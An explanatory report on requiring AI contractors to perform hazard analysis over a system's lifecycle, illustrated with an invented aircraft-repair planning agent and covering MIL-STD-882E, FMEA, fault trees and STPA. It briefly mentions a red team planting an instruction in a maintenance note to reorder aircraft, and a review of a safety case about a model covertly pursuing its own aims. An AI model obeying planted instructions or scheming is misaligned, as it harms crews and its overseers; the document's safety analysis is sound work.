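# Mandatory hazard analysis by AI contractors across a system's lifecycle

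## What hazard analysis is and what a duty on AI contractors would cover

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, with a record of what its makers do about each one. Engineers have long used it for aircraft, weapons, medical devices and industrial plant. Some researchers and advocacy groups want laws or contracts to require similar practices of AI companies. The duty discussed here would fall on the contractor, the company hired to supply an AI system, usually to a government. The contractor may also be the developer, the company that built the model, or it may have bought access to another company's model. Either way, it would have to look for hazards from the system's first concept to its retirement, reduce those it found, and keep the record up to date.

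### The basic terms

An invented example, with invented figures, will help explain the terms used below. Suppose a military depot repairs airplanes and helicopters, and a contractor supplies it with an agent, a program in which a large language model reads data and proposes actions. Each morning the agent reads the maintenance notes, the parts stock and the flight schedule, and recommends the order in which mechanics should repair the waiting aircraft. A human supervisor approves the order or changes it.

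A loss is an outcome that the depot must avoid, such as the death of a crew or the destruction of an aircraft. Military standards call it a mishap. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a hazard as a system state that leads to losses when combined with worst-case conditions in the environment. At the depot, one hazard is that a helicopter with a cracked rotor blade is far down the repair queue and nothing marks it as grounded. Nobody has been harmed yet, but a squadron short of aircraft might take that helicopter. Because the definition covers worst-case conditions, the contractor cannot dismiss the hazard by assuming that no squadron would ever fly an unrepaired helicopter.

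Causal factors are the things that bring the hazard about. For example, the agent might misread a mechanic's abbreviation, or the supervisor might approve the queue without reading it. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, which deals with military AI that advises human decision-makers, names corrupt or outdated data, misalignment and compromise by an adversary as causes. The hazard is the same whether an intruder deletes the word "crack" from a note or a mechanic forgets to type it, but the remedies differ.

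A mitigation removes a hazard, makes it less likely or limits its harm. For example, the contractor could add a rule outside the language model that grounds any aircraft with an open safety-critical defect. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. Here, a mechanic may log the crack under the wrong code, so that the rule never applies. Risk acceptance is a formal decision to tolerate the residual risk, made by a named person with the authority to do so, perhaps the depot's commander in this case.

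Risk combines how severe a hazard is with how likely it is. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Khlaaf (2023) offers a template that grades severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The cracked blade might rate 1D, catastrophic but remote, and the analyst grades it again after every round of mitigation. The frequency grade is much harder to defend than the severity grade. Khlaaf treats the likelihood of AI failures as an open problem because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. In *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*, Berzins (2021) adds that ordinary risk analysis assumes that probabilities stay constant over time, while the chance of hostile action differs greatly between peace and war.

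### Four activities that resemble it

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. *Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, Brown and Khlaaf's submission to the White House science office, argues that this evaluation should come before risk assessment, because an assessor needs to know a system's capacities and limits before judging what harm it could do. At the depot, evaluators might compare the agent with expert planners on 1,000 past decisions. Suppose 970 of these concern airplanes and 30 concern helicopters. If the agent gets every airplane right and every helicopter wrong, it scores 97 per cent. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) describes this problem in a program that identifies aircraft parts, where a good average can hide complete failure on helicopter parts if they are rare. A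 hazard analysis starts from the crash and works out which aircraft could suffer it, which gives analysts a reason to separate helicopters from airplanes before anyone computes an average.

Red-teaming is a paid attempt to make a system misbehave. According to Khlaaf, the term changed meaning when it moved from cybersecurity, where a red team tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. In AI, a red team usually probes a model for harmful outputs, which she thinks is closer to boundary or stress testing. A red team at the depot might hide an instruction in a maintenance note and get the agent to move one squadron's aircraft to the front. It could easily overlook a supervisor's screen that lists the aircraft without their defects, because that fault occurs without any clever input.

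Incident reporting begins after something has gone wrong, or nearly has. For example, a pilot finds a cracked blade before take-off, the depot files a report, and the contractor corrects the cause. Reports can reveal causes that no analyst imagined, but a year without incidents is weak evidence that a system is safe. Kroll and Berzins warn against confusing a lack of experienced problems with a lack of problems. An organisation that drifts slightly outside safe limits without an accident may come to regard the drift as normal.

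A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hazard analysis supplies much of its material. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that the writers of a safety case have to break the risk down before they know which claims need evidence. Even when the argument is clear, a reader may be unable to judge how thoroughly its writers looked for hazards. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers studied Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. They praised the argument's explicit structure, but they had no access to any underlying hazard records, if such records existed, and could not tell whether "model" included the memory, tools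 and guardrails around it. A safety case for the depot could likewise prove that the agent never neglects a grounded aircraft, but fail to consider an aircraft that should have been grounded and wasn't.

### Two older methods of analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. The analyst lists each component, writes down every way in which it could fail, and traces what the failure would do to the whole system. In a common version the analyst also scores severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores into a priority number that helps decide what to fix first. One line for the depot might look like this:

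| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that passes maintenance notes to the agent | Cuts off long notes | Agent never sees the crack, and the helicopter drops down the queue | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 | Block the note and alert the supervisor |

If the alert brings the detection score down to 2, the priority number falls to 54. Multiplying the scores can give a trivial fault the same priority as a serious one. A fault with a severity of 3, an occurrence of 9 and a detection score of 6 also comes to 162, even though it wouldn't kill anyone.

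Fault tree analysis works downwards from a single unwanted event, such as "a helicopter with a cracked blade stays in service". The analyst asks what would have to happen to produce it, and repeats the question for each answer until none needs further explanation. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. For the helicopter to stay in service, the agent must rank it too low AND the supervisor must let the order stand. The agent ranks it too low if the note loses its last line OR the model misjudges the crack. If those two causes have chances of 1 and 2 in 1,000, the OR gate yields about 3 in 1,000. If the supervisor misses one error in ten, the AND gate yields 3 in 10,000. This assumes that the supervisor judges independently of the agent, but Kroll and Berzins cite studies in which people rated machine advice below human advice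 yet followed it more often. A supervisor who lets through nine bad recommendations in ten raises the figure to 27 in 10,000 without changing the structure of the tree.

Specialists disagree on whether these methods suit AI. Khlaaf argues that they do not, because they were developed for hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software fails systematically, through faults in its design, and analysing parts separately misses failures that emerge from the whole system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends both methods for AI models, along with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which looks for hazards in how a system's parts control one another. The depot example suggests that Khlaaf's objection applies most to the methods' calculations, since the table and the tree each revealed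 a plausible fault before anyone supplied a number. Khlaaf accepts FMEA as part of a wider analysis that covers the system's behaviour.

### Hazards across the lifecycle

Even a good hazard analysis becomes outdated, because some hazards become apparent only as the system moves through its lifecycle. At the concept stage, the goal itself can create a hazard. If the depot asks for as many flyable aircraft per week as possible, an agent that delivers exactly that may put quick repairs first and delay the long, dangerous ones. Khlaaf objects to equating safety with a system's fidelity to its makers' intentions because those intentions can cause the harm. At the design stage, designers decide what the supervisor sees. If the screen shows the order of repairs without the reasons for it, the supervisor, who is the only person who could catch a mistake, has no way to notice one.

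A model can learn misleading patterns from the records it is trained on. Kroll and Berzins describe a project to decide which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home, in which a model learned that asthma meant low risk. Asthma patients actually face higher risk, but those in the data had done well because hospitals admitted them at once, some directly to critical care. The depot's history could mislead the agent in the same way. If mechanics always pulled helicopters with gearbox vibration out of service immediately, few of those helicopters went on to fail, and the agent may learn that vibration is harmless.

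Testing might then reveal that the agent repeats yesterday's queue, without alerting anyone, when the parts database goes down. After deployment, supervisors who have agreed with the agent for months check it less, and their skill at prioritizing repairs fades from lack of practice. The human safeguard in the original analysis gradually disappears.

An update can create a hazard that no earlier analysis could have found. Suppose the first model treats an empty inspection field as "not inspected" and moves the aircraft up the queue. The developer then replaces it with a newer version that scores better on general tests but treats the same blank as "no defects found". The system now has a new hazard, although the contractor has not changed its own code. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recalls two cases in which a single faulty change to conventional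 software caused large losses. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

Retiring a system can also create hazards. If the depot switches the agent off, a parts-ordering program might keep reading the agent's last list. It would then buy components for aircraft that left months ago, while the helicopters now in the hangar wait for parts.

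### Where the proposal comes from

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published two early policy documents related to the idea, though neither asks for hazard analysis by contractors. The institute's *Cybersecurity and AI* (2023) calls for minimum security requirements for developers, registration of large training runs, and licences that depend on independent audits before deployment. It also calls for strict liability when AI systems facilitate or cause harm, meaning that a developer pays even if it was not careless.

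The Future of Life Institute's *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024), addressed to the US cybersecurity agency, repeats those requests and comes somewhat closer to calling for hazard analysis. The institute observes that no comprehensive risk assessments exist for AI systems across their many uses. Citing Khlaaf, it also complains that AI security borrows terms from system safety engineering and often misreads them. The remedies it proposes are still audits, licences, liability and agreed terminology. An audit against minimum standards can show that a company met them, but it does not by itself oblige the company to look for dangers the standards missed.

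Khlaaf supplies the missing search and recommends building it on MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. She proposes a framework for developers and auditors, but no legal duty to use it. The closest proposal to a duty on contractors is in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It asks Congress to require military AI systems to demonstrate robustness, oversight and verification, among other standards, before the government awards a contract. A standardised model card would report the assessments performed and the known failure modes. ARI reasons that brittleness and opacity are design problems, which operators can do little about once a system is in the field. That is a good argument for an early check, but a check before the award could not have caught the depot's misread blank field, because an update introduced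 that error.

### Seven points that a duty has to settle

Anyone drafting a duty for the whole lifecycle would have to combine pieces of these proposals and answer seven questions.

1. Whom does it bind? The depot's contractor knows the depot and the developer knows the model, and tracing the blank-field hazard takes both kinds of knowledge. Future of Life Institute (2026), in a summary of a model bill, accuses developers of using contracts to push responsibility onto smaller providers that can barely test or fix the underlying model.

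2. Which systems does it cover? The same bill covers only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Among other conditions, their training must have taken more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic steps. Brown and Khlaaf oppose a general licensing scheme for AI and want rules that largely follow the practice of each sector, with lighter treatment for uses that are not mission-critical. A depot agent built on a small model would escape the compute threshold, but a rule about aircraft maintenance could still catch it.

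3. Which method must the company use? The rule can name one or leave the choice open, and an open choice allows a contractor to pick whichever method finds least. Khlaaf would at least require a description of the conditions in which the system should work, known as an operational design domain, and a separate assessment for each intended use.

4. When must the company repeat the analysis? Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a Pentagon toolkit for responsible AI, quotes a rule for autonomous weapons. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. The depot agent is no weapon, so it would need a rule of its own, and somebody would have to decide whether a new language model counts as a substantial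 change.

5. Who checks the result? Trail of Bits, the security firm where Khlaaf worked, urged the US telecommunications agency NTIA to treat independence as a pillar of AI auditing. Independence costs time and requires access. The six reviewers of the Google DeepMind case each gave about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all, to one published argument, and had little contact with the company.

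6. Who accepts the residual risk? *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that the military push for AI leaves life-or-death thresholds to technologists instead of governing and legislative bodies. At the depot, a contractor that signed for the remaining risk would be accepting it on behalf of crews it does not command.

7. What happens on failure? If a contractor skips the analysis or does it badly, the buyer could withhold payment or end the contract. If the contractor does everything properly and a helicopter crashes anyway, those penalties have nothing to attach to, whereas strict liability would still apply. The Future of Life Institute bill reserves it for catastrophes: 100 or more deaths, 500 or more serious injuries, $1 billion or more in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any twelve months. The loss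 of one helicopter and its crew would fall far below that line.

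## The United States military standard for system safety

Smith (2008), in *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*, traces the American military's standard for hazard analysis back to July 1969. The current edition is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), which the department amended slightly in 2023. It covers hardware and software from design to disposal, and its definition of software includes commercial products and reused code. A contractor that builds the depot agent on a language model therefore can't leave the model out of the analysis just because another company made it.

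### The eight steps

The contractor shares the work with a programme manager, the government official who runs the purchase. The process has eight steps, and they may have to return to earlier steps as the design changes.

1. Document the approach. They write down how they will manage hazards and which requirements apply, and pass those requirements on to subcontractors.
2. Identify hazards. The search takes in hardware, software, the people who use the system and the setting they use it in, and it draws on accident records from similar systems.
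3. Assess the risk. Each hazard gets a severity category and a probability level.
4. Identify mitigations, and estimate how far each would reduce the risk.
5. Reduce the risk. They choose among the mitigations by cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and put the chosen ones in place.
6. Verify the result. At the depot, testers might enter a note about a cracked blade and confirm that the system grounds the helicopter.
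7. Accept the remaining risk. A government official signs for it before the system exposes anyone to the hazard.
8. Manage the risk for the rest of the system's life, as its users, software and missions change.

The government's programme office is responsible for the eighth step. At the depot, officials who may know little about the language model would have to notice what an update had changed, unless the contract kept the contractor involved.

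The definition of a mishap causes a different difficulty, because the Department of Defense limits the term to unintentional death, injury or damage. The term clearly covers deaths caused by a mechanic forgetting an entry. But an intruder who deletes the entry intends the deaths, so a contractor could argue that this is a matter for the security team.

### Grading a risk

A catastrophic hazard (category 1) could kill or totally disable someone, cause significant, irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. A critical hazard (category 2) could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal hazard (category 3) could make someone miss a day's work or cost the government at least $100,000, and a negligible hazard (category 4) does less harm than that. The cracked blade belongs in category 1 because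 a crash could kill the crew.

Analysts combine the category with a probability level to find the risk:

| Probability level, with example range | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
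| D, remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The numerical ranges come from an optional appendix. A sixth probability level, F, is only for hazards that have been eliminated. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot lower a hazard to that level, so the risk from a catastrophic hazard stays at medium or above until the hazard is eliminated.

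The depot's fault tree shows how sensitive these grades are. It gave a 3 in 10,000 chance that a helicopter with a cracked blade stays in service, or 27 in 10,000 if the supervisor lets nearly every mistake through. On the pessimistic assumption that every such helicopter crashes, the first probability is "remote" and the risk "serious", while the second is "occasional" and the risk "high". The grade also depends on whether the analyst counts one cracked blade or many. Over 100 cracked blades, the 3 in 10,000 chance grows to about 3 in 100, which is "probable", so the risk is high even with an attentive supervisor. The standard requires the programme to record any numerical definitions it uses, so a reviewer can at least see which count the analyst chose.

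### The order of preference among mitigations

The standard ranks mitigations from most to least effective, and the contractor should move down the list only when the better options are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough.

The best choice is a design without the hazard. The depot could restrict the agent to cosmetic repairs, so that its ranking never affects an unsafe aircraft. The second choice is a design change that makes the mishap less likely or less severe, such as replacing free-text notes with fixed defect codes that the model can't misread. The third is an engineered feature that interrupts the chain of events, like the depot's automatic grounding rule. The fourth is a warning device, such as an alarm when a helicopter with a recorded crack drops down the queue. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment are the last choice.

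The Department of Defense advises against relying only on the lowest-ranked group of safeguards, which includes procedures, for catastrophic or critical hazards. An instruction to have a person check the agent's work is a procedure, so a contractor who offers human review as the only safeguard against a crash is relying on that group alone. However, the standard calls for the lowest acceptable risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, so a contractor can argue that a better design would take too long.

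### The hazard record and the signature

The contractor logs every hazard in a hazard tracking system. For the cracked blade, the entry would include the causal factors, the possible mishap, the initial risk and the target risk, the mitigations considered and chosen, and the evidence that they work. A contract can require more detail, including the software release to which each mitigation applies and a log of every change to the entry. The government can access the record and receives rights to its data. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had no comparable record to consult.

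The Department of Defense, not the contractor, decides whether to accept a risk. Its instruction on the engineering of defence systems, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), assigns that decision by risk level. The programme manager accepts low and medium risks, and the programme executive officer accepts serious ones. High risks go to either the component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a military service, or the department's own acquisition executive. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must formally agree first. At the depot, this would be someone of equal rank to the accepting official, from the command whose crews fly the helicopters.

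This arrangement addresses the objection that technologists set life-and-death thresholds, but it makes the grading more contentious. If an analyst changes the cracked blade's probability from remote to improbable, the risk falls from serious to medium. The programme manager, who also answers for cost and schedule, can then sign off on the risk without the users' formal agreement.

### What the contract has to name

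The instruction tells the government's lead systems engineer to use the method in MIL-STD-882E. A contractor's duty comes from its contract. If the contract cites the standard and nothing more, the definitions and general requirements bind the contractor, including the eight steps, the matrix and the software rules. The standard also describes more specific tasks, and each one binds only if the contract names it. These are five of them:

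| Task | What the contractor must do | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 102, system safety program plan | Set out the methods, staff, resources and responsibilities for the safety work | Name the engineer who will investigate the language model |
| 201, preliminary hazard list | List hazards and their causal factors soon after work on the concept begins | Review old accident reports for aircraft that flew with known defects |
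| 202, preliminary hazard analysis | Grade each hazard and propose mitigations | Grade the cracked blade and propose the grounding rule |
| 205, system hazard analysis | Look for hazards where parts of the system meet, including human error and shared causes of failure | Find that long notes lose their last line on the way to the agent |
| 208, functional hazard analysis | Work out what happens when each function fails, degrades or acts at the wrong time, and rate the software | Ask what follows if the agent repeats yesterday's queue |

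Revision D, dated February 2000 and reproduced in the Department of Defense's *MIL STD 882D System Safety* (2016), moved the task descriptions out of the standard and into a separate reference collection as part of a reform of defence purchasing. After government and industry both asked for them back, Revision E restored them and added several new tasks, including Task 208.

The choice of tasks matters most after delivery. Tasks 205 and 208 both require the contractor to update its analysis when the design changes, and Task 205 expressly mentions software changes. If the depot's contract includes Task 205, the contractor must reconsider its analysis when a new model replaces the old one, and may discover that the new model misreads blank inspection fields. If the contract names no tasks, the contractor has no such explicit duty. The appendix on choosing tasks recommends roughly estimating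 the time and effort each would take, so that the programme can select what its schedule and budget allow. A programme short of money may therefore omit the analysis that could have revealed the error.

When somebody else develops the software, Task 205 also requires the contractor to obtain the results of each development phase and use them in its analysis. If the contractor finds a hazard that only the developer can fix, it reports this to the programme manager, who can arrange for the developer to be directed to act. This procedure works when the developer is another defence contractor, but a company that sells one language model to millions of customers might refuse to share its development records and may have no contract that lets the programme manager direct it.

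### Why software gets no failure probability

Like Khlaaf, the Department of Defense considers measured failure rates unsuitable for software, because programs are usually specific to one application and past data can't supply a failure rate for a single function. The depot's fault tree went against this guidance by giving the model a 2 in 1,000 chance of misjudging a crack. Nobody could defend that figure for notes written in a style new to the model.

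Instead, analysts ask how severe the mishap could be and how much control the software has. They place each software function in one of five control categories and read off a software criticality index:

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hardware that matters for safety, with no possibility of a planned intervention in time to prevent a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
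| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
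| 5, no safety impact | Has no control over safety and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigour, meaning the minimum analysis and testing that the software must receive. Index 5 requires no further analysis or testing. At index 4, the contractor runs safety-specific tests. At index 3, it runs these tests in depth and also analyses the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. A low index does not by itself make the software unacceptable.

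If the contractor does not complete the tasks for index 1, the software's contribution to risk is recorded as high. For index 2 it is recorded as serious, for index 3 as medium and for index 4 as low. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that the right official can accept the risk. The standard therefore treats a lack of knowledge about the software as a risk, which is useful for products whose makers cannot fully explain them.

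### The depot agent under two arrangements

Suppose first that a mechanic reviews each recommendation before anyone acts on it. The possible mishap is catastrophic, so the index comes from that column of the table. The control category depends on what besides the mechanic could stop a bad recommendation. For software that informs critical decisions, category 3 requires several redundant, independent safeguards against each hazard, and the mechanic is only one. If the mechanic reads the agent's summary instead of the inspection record, the review isn't independent either.

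The contractor could make a better case by showing the mechanic the original record, keeping the automatic grounding rule and confirming that squadrons inspect the blades before every flight. Those safeguards make category 3 defensible and give an index of 2, which requires the contractor to analyse the requirements, architecture and design, and to test in depth for safety. If the mechanic were the only safeguard, a cautious analyst would choose category 2, and the index would be 1.

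Suppose the depot drops the mechanic's review and connects the agent to its maintenance system, so that the agent itself issues work orders and marks aircraft as available to squadrons. The categories refer to control over hardware. If squadrons fly whatever the agent lists as available, the contractor would have a weak argument that the agent lacks such control because it only edits a list. If nothing could catch an error in time, the agent belongs in category 1. If the grounding rule could still catch one, category 2 is arguable. For a catastrophic hazard, both categories lead to index 1, so the contractor must also analyse the code.

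The software and the model's error rate are the same in both arrangements. If the analysis were unfinished, the risk would be serious with the full set of safeguards, and the program executive officer would decide whether to accept it. With automatic execution, the risk would be high, and the decision would go to the component acquisition executive. The depot's removal of a check would therefore require a decision from a more senior official.

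An optional appendix grades software defects by how many independent safeguards remain after the defect occurs. For a catastrophic or critical mishap, the risk is high if none remain, serious if one does, medium if two do and low if three do. The mechanic and the grounding rule both rely on the inspection record, so one missing entry would defeat them both. Only the pre-flight inspection would remain, and the risk would be serious rather than the low risk that three independent safeguards would give.

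### What breaks down for machine learning

Each index from 1 to 3 depends on engineers being able to analyse the software. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) argue that engineers often can't analyse a trained model. All three work on weapons and safety for the US Navy, whose ordnance safety office funded the research. They wrote that no guidance then existed for analysing the safety of machine-learning functions, and that this would prevent such systems from being certified for deployment.

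The first difficulty is with requirements. Engineers verify conventional software by checking that it behaves as specified. Nobody can specify every phrase a mechanic might use to describe a crack, so the training examples serve as part of the specification. Nagy and colleagues point out that a model's measured performance is always specific to the context of its training data. They also ask what it would mean to analyse the architecture, design or code of a neural network that its developer barely understands. This question applies to index 2 as well as index 1, since both require design analysis.

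Language models also pose a problem for test coverage. Safety engineers often use a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, the depot's rule grounds an aircraft if a defect is both open and safety-critical. Three tests are enough: one in which both conditions are true and the aircraft is grounded, and one for each condition in which only that condition is true and the aircraft is not grounded. A language model has no such list of conditions. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, and tests can exercise every line of the code that runs the model without revealing how it will treat a particular note.

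Testing every possible input is just as infeasible. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different 20-word notes. Most are nonsense, but even the tiny fraction that make sense are too many to test. Nagy and colleagues concede that exhaustive testing is possible in theory for some designs, but they find that it takes so much computing time that even small systems are almost impossible to analyse. Real conditions also produce rare cases that the testers did not anticipate.

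Retraining also complicates the timing of risk acceptance. Slides published by the National Defense Industrial Association state that a risk acceptance is valid for a given configuration and operating environment, and a new version of the model changes the configuration. If the developer updates the model every month, the programme must repeat its analysis every month, keep using an older version, or rely on an acceptance signed for an earlier version. The standard requires a new acceptance when someone finds a new hazard or a higher risk, but finding either requires someone to analyse the new version first.

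Nagy and colleagues propose giving the model less control. For a catastrophic hazard, they regard category 3 as the safest achievable when the software controls hardware or supplies safety-critical information. This category lowers the index to 2 and removes the requirement for code analysis, which they think is probably impossible for a trained model. They also offer templates for the hazard analyses, suggest level-of-rigour tasks specific to machine learning, and ask whether a technique other than AI could do the job.

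They developed these ideas on a fictional system based on real naval research. Two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient, and delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. The robots follow satellite navigation for most of the route. Near the recipient, a separate function hands control to an image-recognition network, which has to pick out the right person among others who may look similar. This limits the network's authority to the last stretch, but a mistake there does the most harm. Because the system is fictional, it can't show whether the safeguards would work, only whether the templates raise useful questions.

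The proposal is sound if the added safeguards are independent. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to achieve, because in many applications the AI may be the only part of the system that reviews the data. If the depot replaced its planners with the agent and kept one supervisor to approve the queue, the paperwork might support a lower level of rigour even though the people who could notice an error had left. Nagy and colleagues' list of stakeholders includes a programme manager who is under pressure to meet a military requirement and accepts the safety risk.

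### Whether there is a revision F

There is no public sign of a revision F. In June 2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still listed the amended revision E as active and most current. According to an undated page on a Department of Defense website, a joint working group is updating the standard.

That group, which the department chartered in September 2021, first considered replacing the standard with one from outside government, because under American law agencies must prefer such standards where practical. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the group identified 31 candidates and judged only one, from the engineering association SAE International, worth a full evaluation. The group then rejected that standard because, among other faults, it had no mandatory risk matrix, no requirement to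 obtain approval before exposing people to a hazard, and no contractually binding language. A purely advisory document also lacks these features, so the list is a fair guide to what makes a standard binding.

The 2023 amendment, Change 1, was mainly about civilian harm. Hales lists a new definition of the term, a reference to requirements for reducing such harm, and minor changes to wording and format. None of the listed edits concerns AI.

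A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that the group's technical experts had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force would write revision F only if the group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office is on the group's organisation chart, so AI may well feature in a new edition, but the presentation does not give the subjects of the gaps.

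Separate Department of Defense guidance covers AI. *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* announces a guide that gives programme managers safety principles for managing, designing and operating unmanned systems, and assesses the state of AI. However, a repair-planning agent is not an unmanned vehicle, and the guide is written for managers, so it does not bind contractors.

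AcqNotes, an unofficial reference site on defence purchasing, states in its summary of MIL-STD-882E that the system safety process must assess hazards from autonomy and AI. The site gives no source for this requirement, which appears neither in the 2012 edition's statement of scope nor among the changes that Hales lists. Even if a later edition did include it, the depot's contractor would learn little, since the standard already treats a language model as software. The contractor would still not know which analysis of a trained model could satisfy index 1 or 2.

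## Analysing an AI system with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) lets the depot's contractor look for hazards without reading the language model's code. Analysts map which people, programs and organisations control one another and what information each gets back, then ask how each relationship could go wrong. The map includes the trained model as a single component. STPA does not replace the code analysis that the military standard requires at index 1, but it can find hazards outside the model that code analysis would miss, such as a supervisor's screen that hides the defects.

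### Losses without a broken part

Older methods such as FMEA and fault tree analysis divide a system into parts or events, study each one separately and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and do not affect one another through feedback loops. Systems with a lot of software often break these conditions, so a loss can occur even when every part meets its requirements. Leveson and Thomas developed STPA, so they have an interest in the argument, but their examples are hard to dismiss.

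The Mars Polar Lander had to shut off its descent engines the moment it touched the ground. Sensors in its legs were there to detect touchdown, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not meant to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread the processor's workload. The software registered the false signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

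In another example, Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles. One pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft ahead and firing a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy missile's way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

The depot's blank inspection field is a similar case, since nothing broke when the new model began to treat it as "no defects found". An FMEA could catch this, but only if somebody thought to list a blank field as something the model might misread.

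Leveson's answer was to treat safety as a problem of control. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), an article about keeping Google's services running, lists four things that any controller needs: a goal, a way to act on the thing it controls, a way to observe that thing, and a model of how it behaves. STPA analysts call the last the process model. If a program has cut some notes short and the supervisor believes that the agent has read every note in full, the supervisor has a faulty process model and will approve a bad queue in good faith.

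### The four steps at the depot

The analysts begin by listing the losses that the depot refuses to accept, such as the death or injury of a crew, the destruction of an aircraft, and a squadron that cannot fly because sound aircraft are stuck in the hangar. They then list the hazards that could lead to each loss. A helicopter whose cracked blade has not been marked could lead to the first two losses, and a needlessly grounded helicopter could lead to the third. The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint that rules it out, such as "no aircraft with a safety-critical defect may be available to fly". They also set the system's boundary around the parts that the depot and its contractor can influence, which here include the program that squadrons use to schedule flights but not the weather.

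In the second step they draw the control structure. For the depot, a first version has five controllers:

- The contractor chooses and updates the model inside the agent, and gets back error reports from the depot.
- The agent proposes a repair order to the supervisor, and gets back the next day's notes, parts data and flight schedule.
- The supervisor approves or changes the order, which tells the mechanics where to start, and gets back a list of finished repairs.
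- The grounding rule blocks aircraft in the scheduling program, and gets back the defect codes that mechanics enter.
- The mechanics inspect and repair the aircraft, and get back what they see and measure.

The list shows that a feedback path is missing. When the supervisor moves a helicopter up the queue, nobody tells the contractor, who could have learned from the correction that the agent misjudges cracks. Google reports the same weakness among teams it introduces to STPA. Most of its developers design the control path carefully but spend less time, if any, on the feedback path, and its trainers often find missing or inadequate feedback.

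The agent's place in the control structure is debatable, because advice that the supervisor can ignore is not control. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) found the same problem in a hospital warning system that advises doctors. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the warnings, the system controls them, whatever its official role. They recommend that analysts judge such roles by context. A depot supervisor who has two minutes to approve 60 aircraft is not really controlling the agent, so the analysts should treat the agent's proposals as control actions.

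In the third step they go through each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four headings, shown here for three of the depot's control actions:

| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes a repair order | Agent leaves a newly arrived aircraft off the list | Agent puts a helicopter with a cracked blade near the bottom | Agent proposes the order before last night's inspection notes arrive | Yesterday's order stays in force after the parts database goes down |
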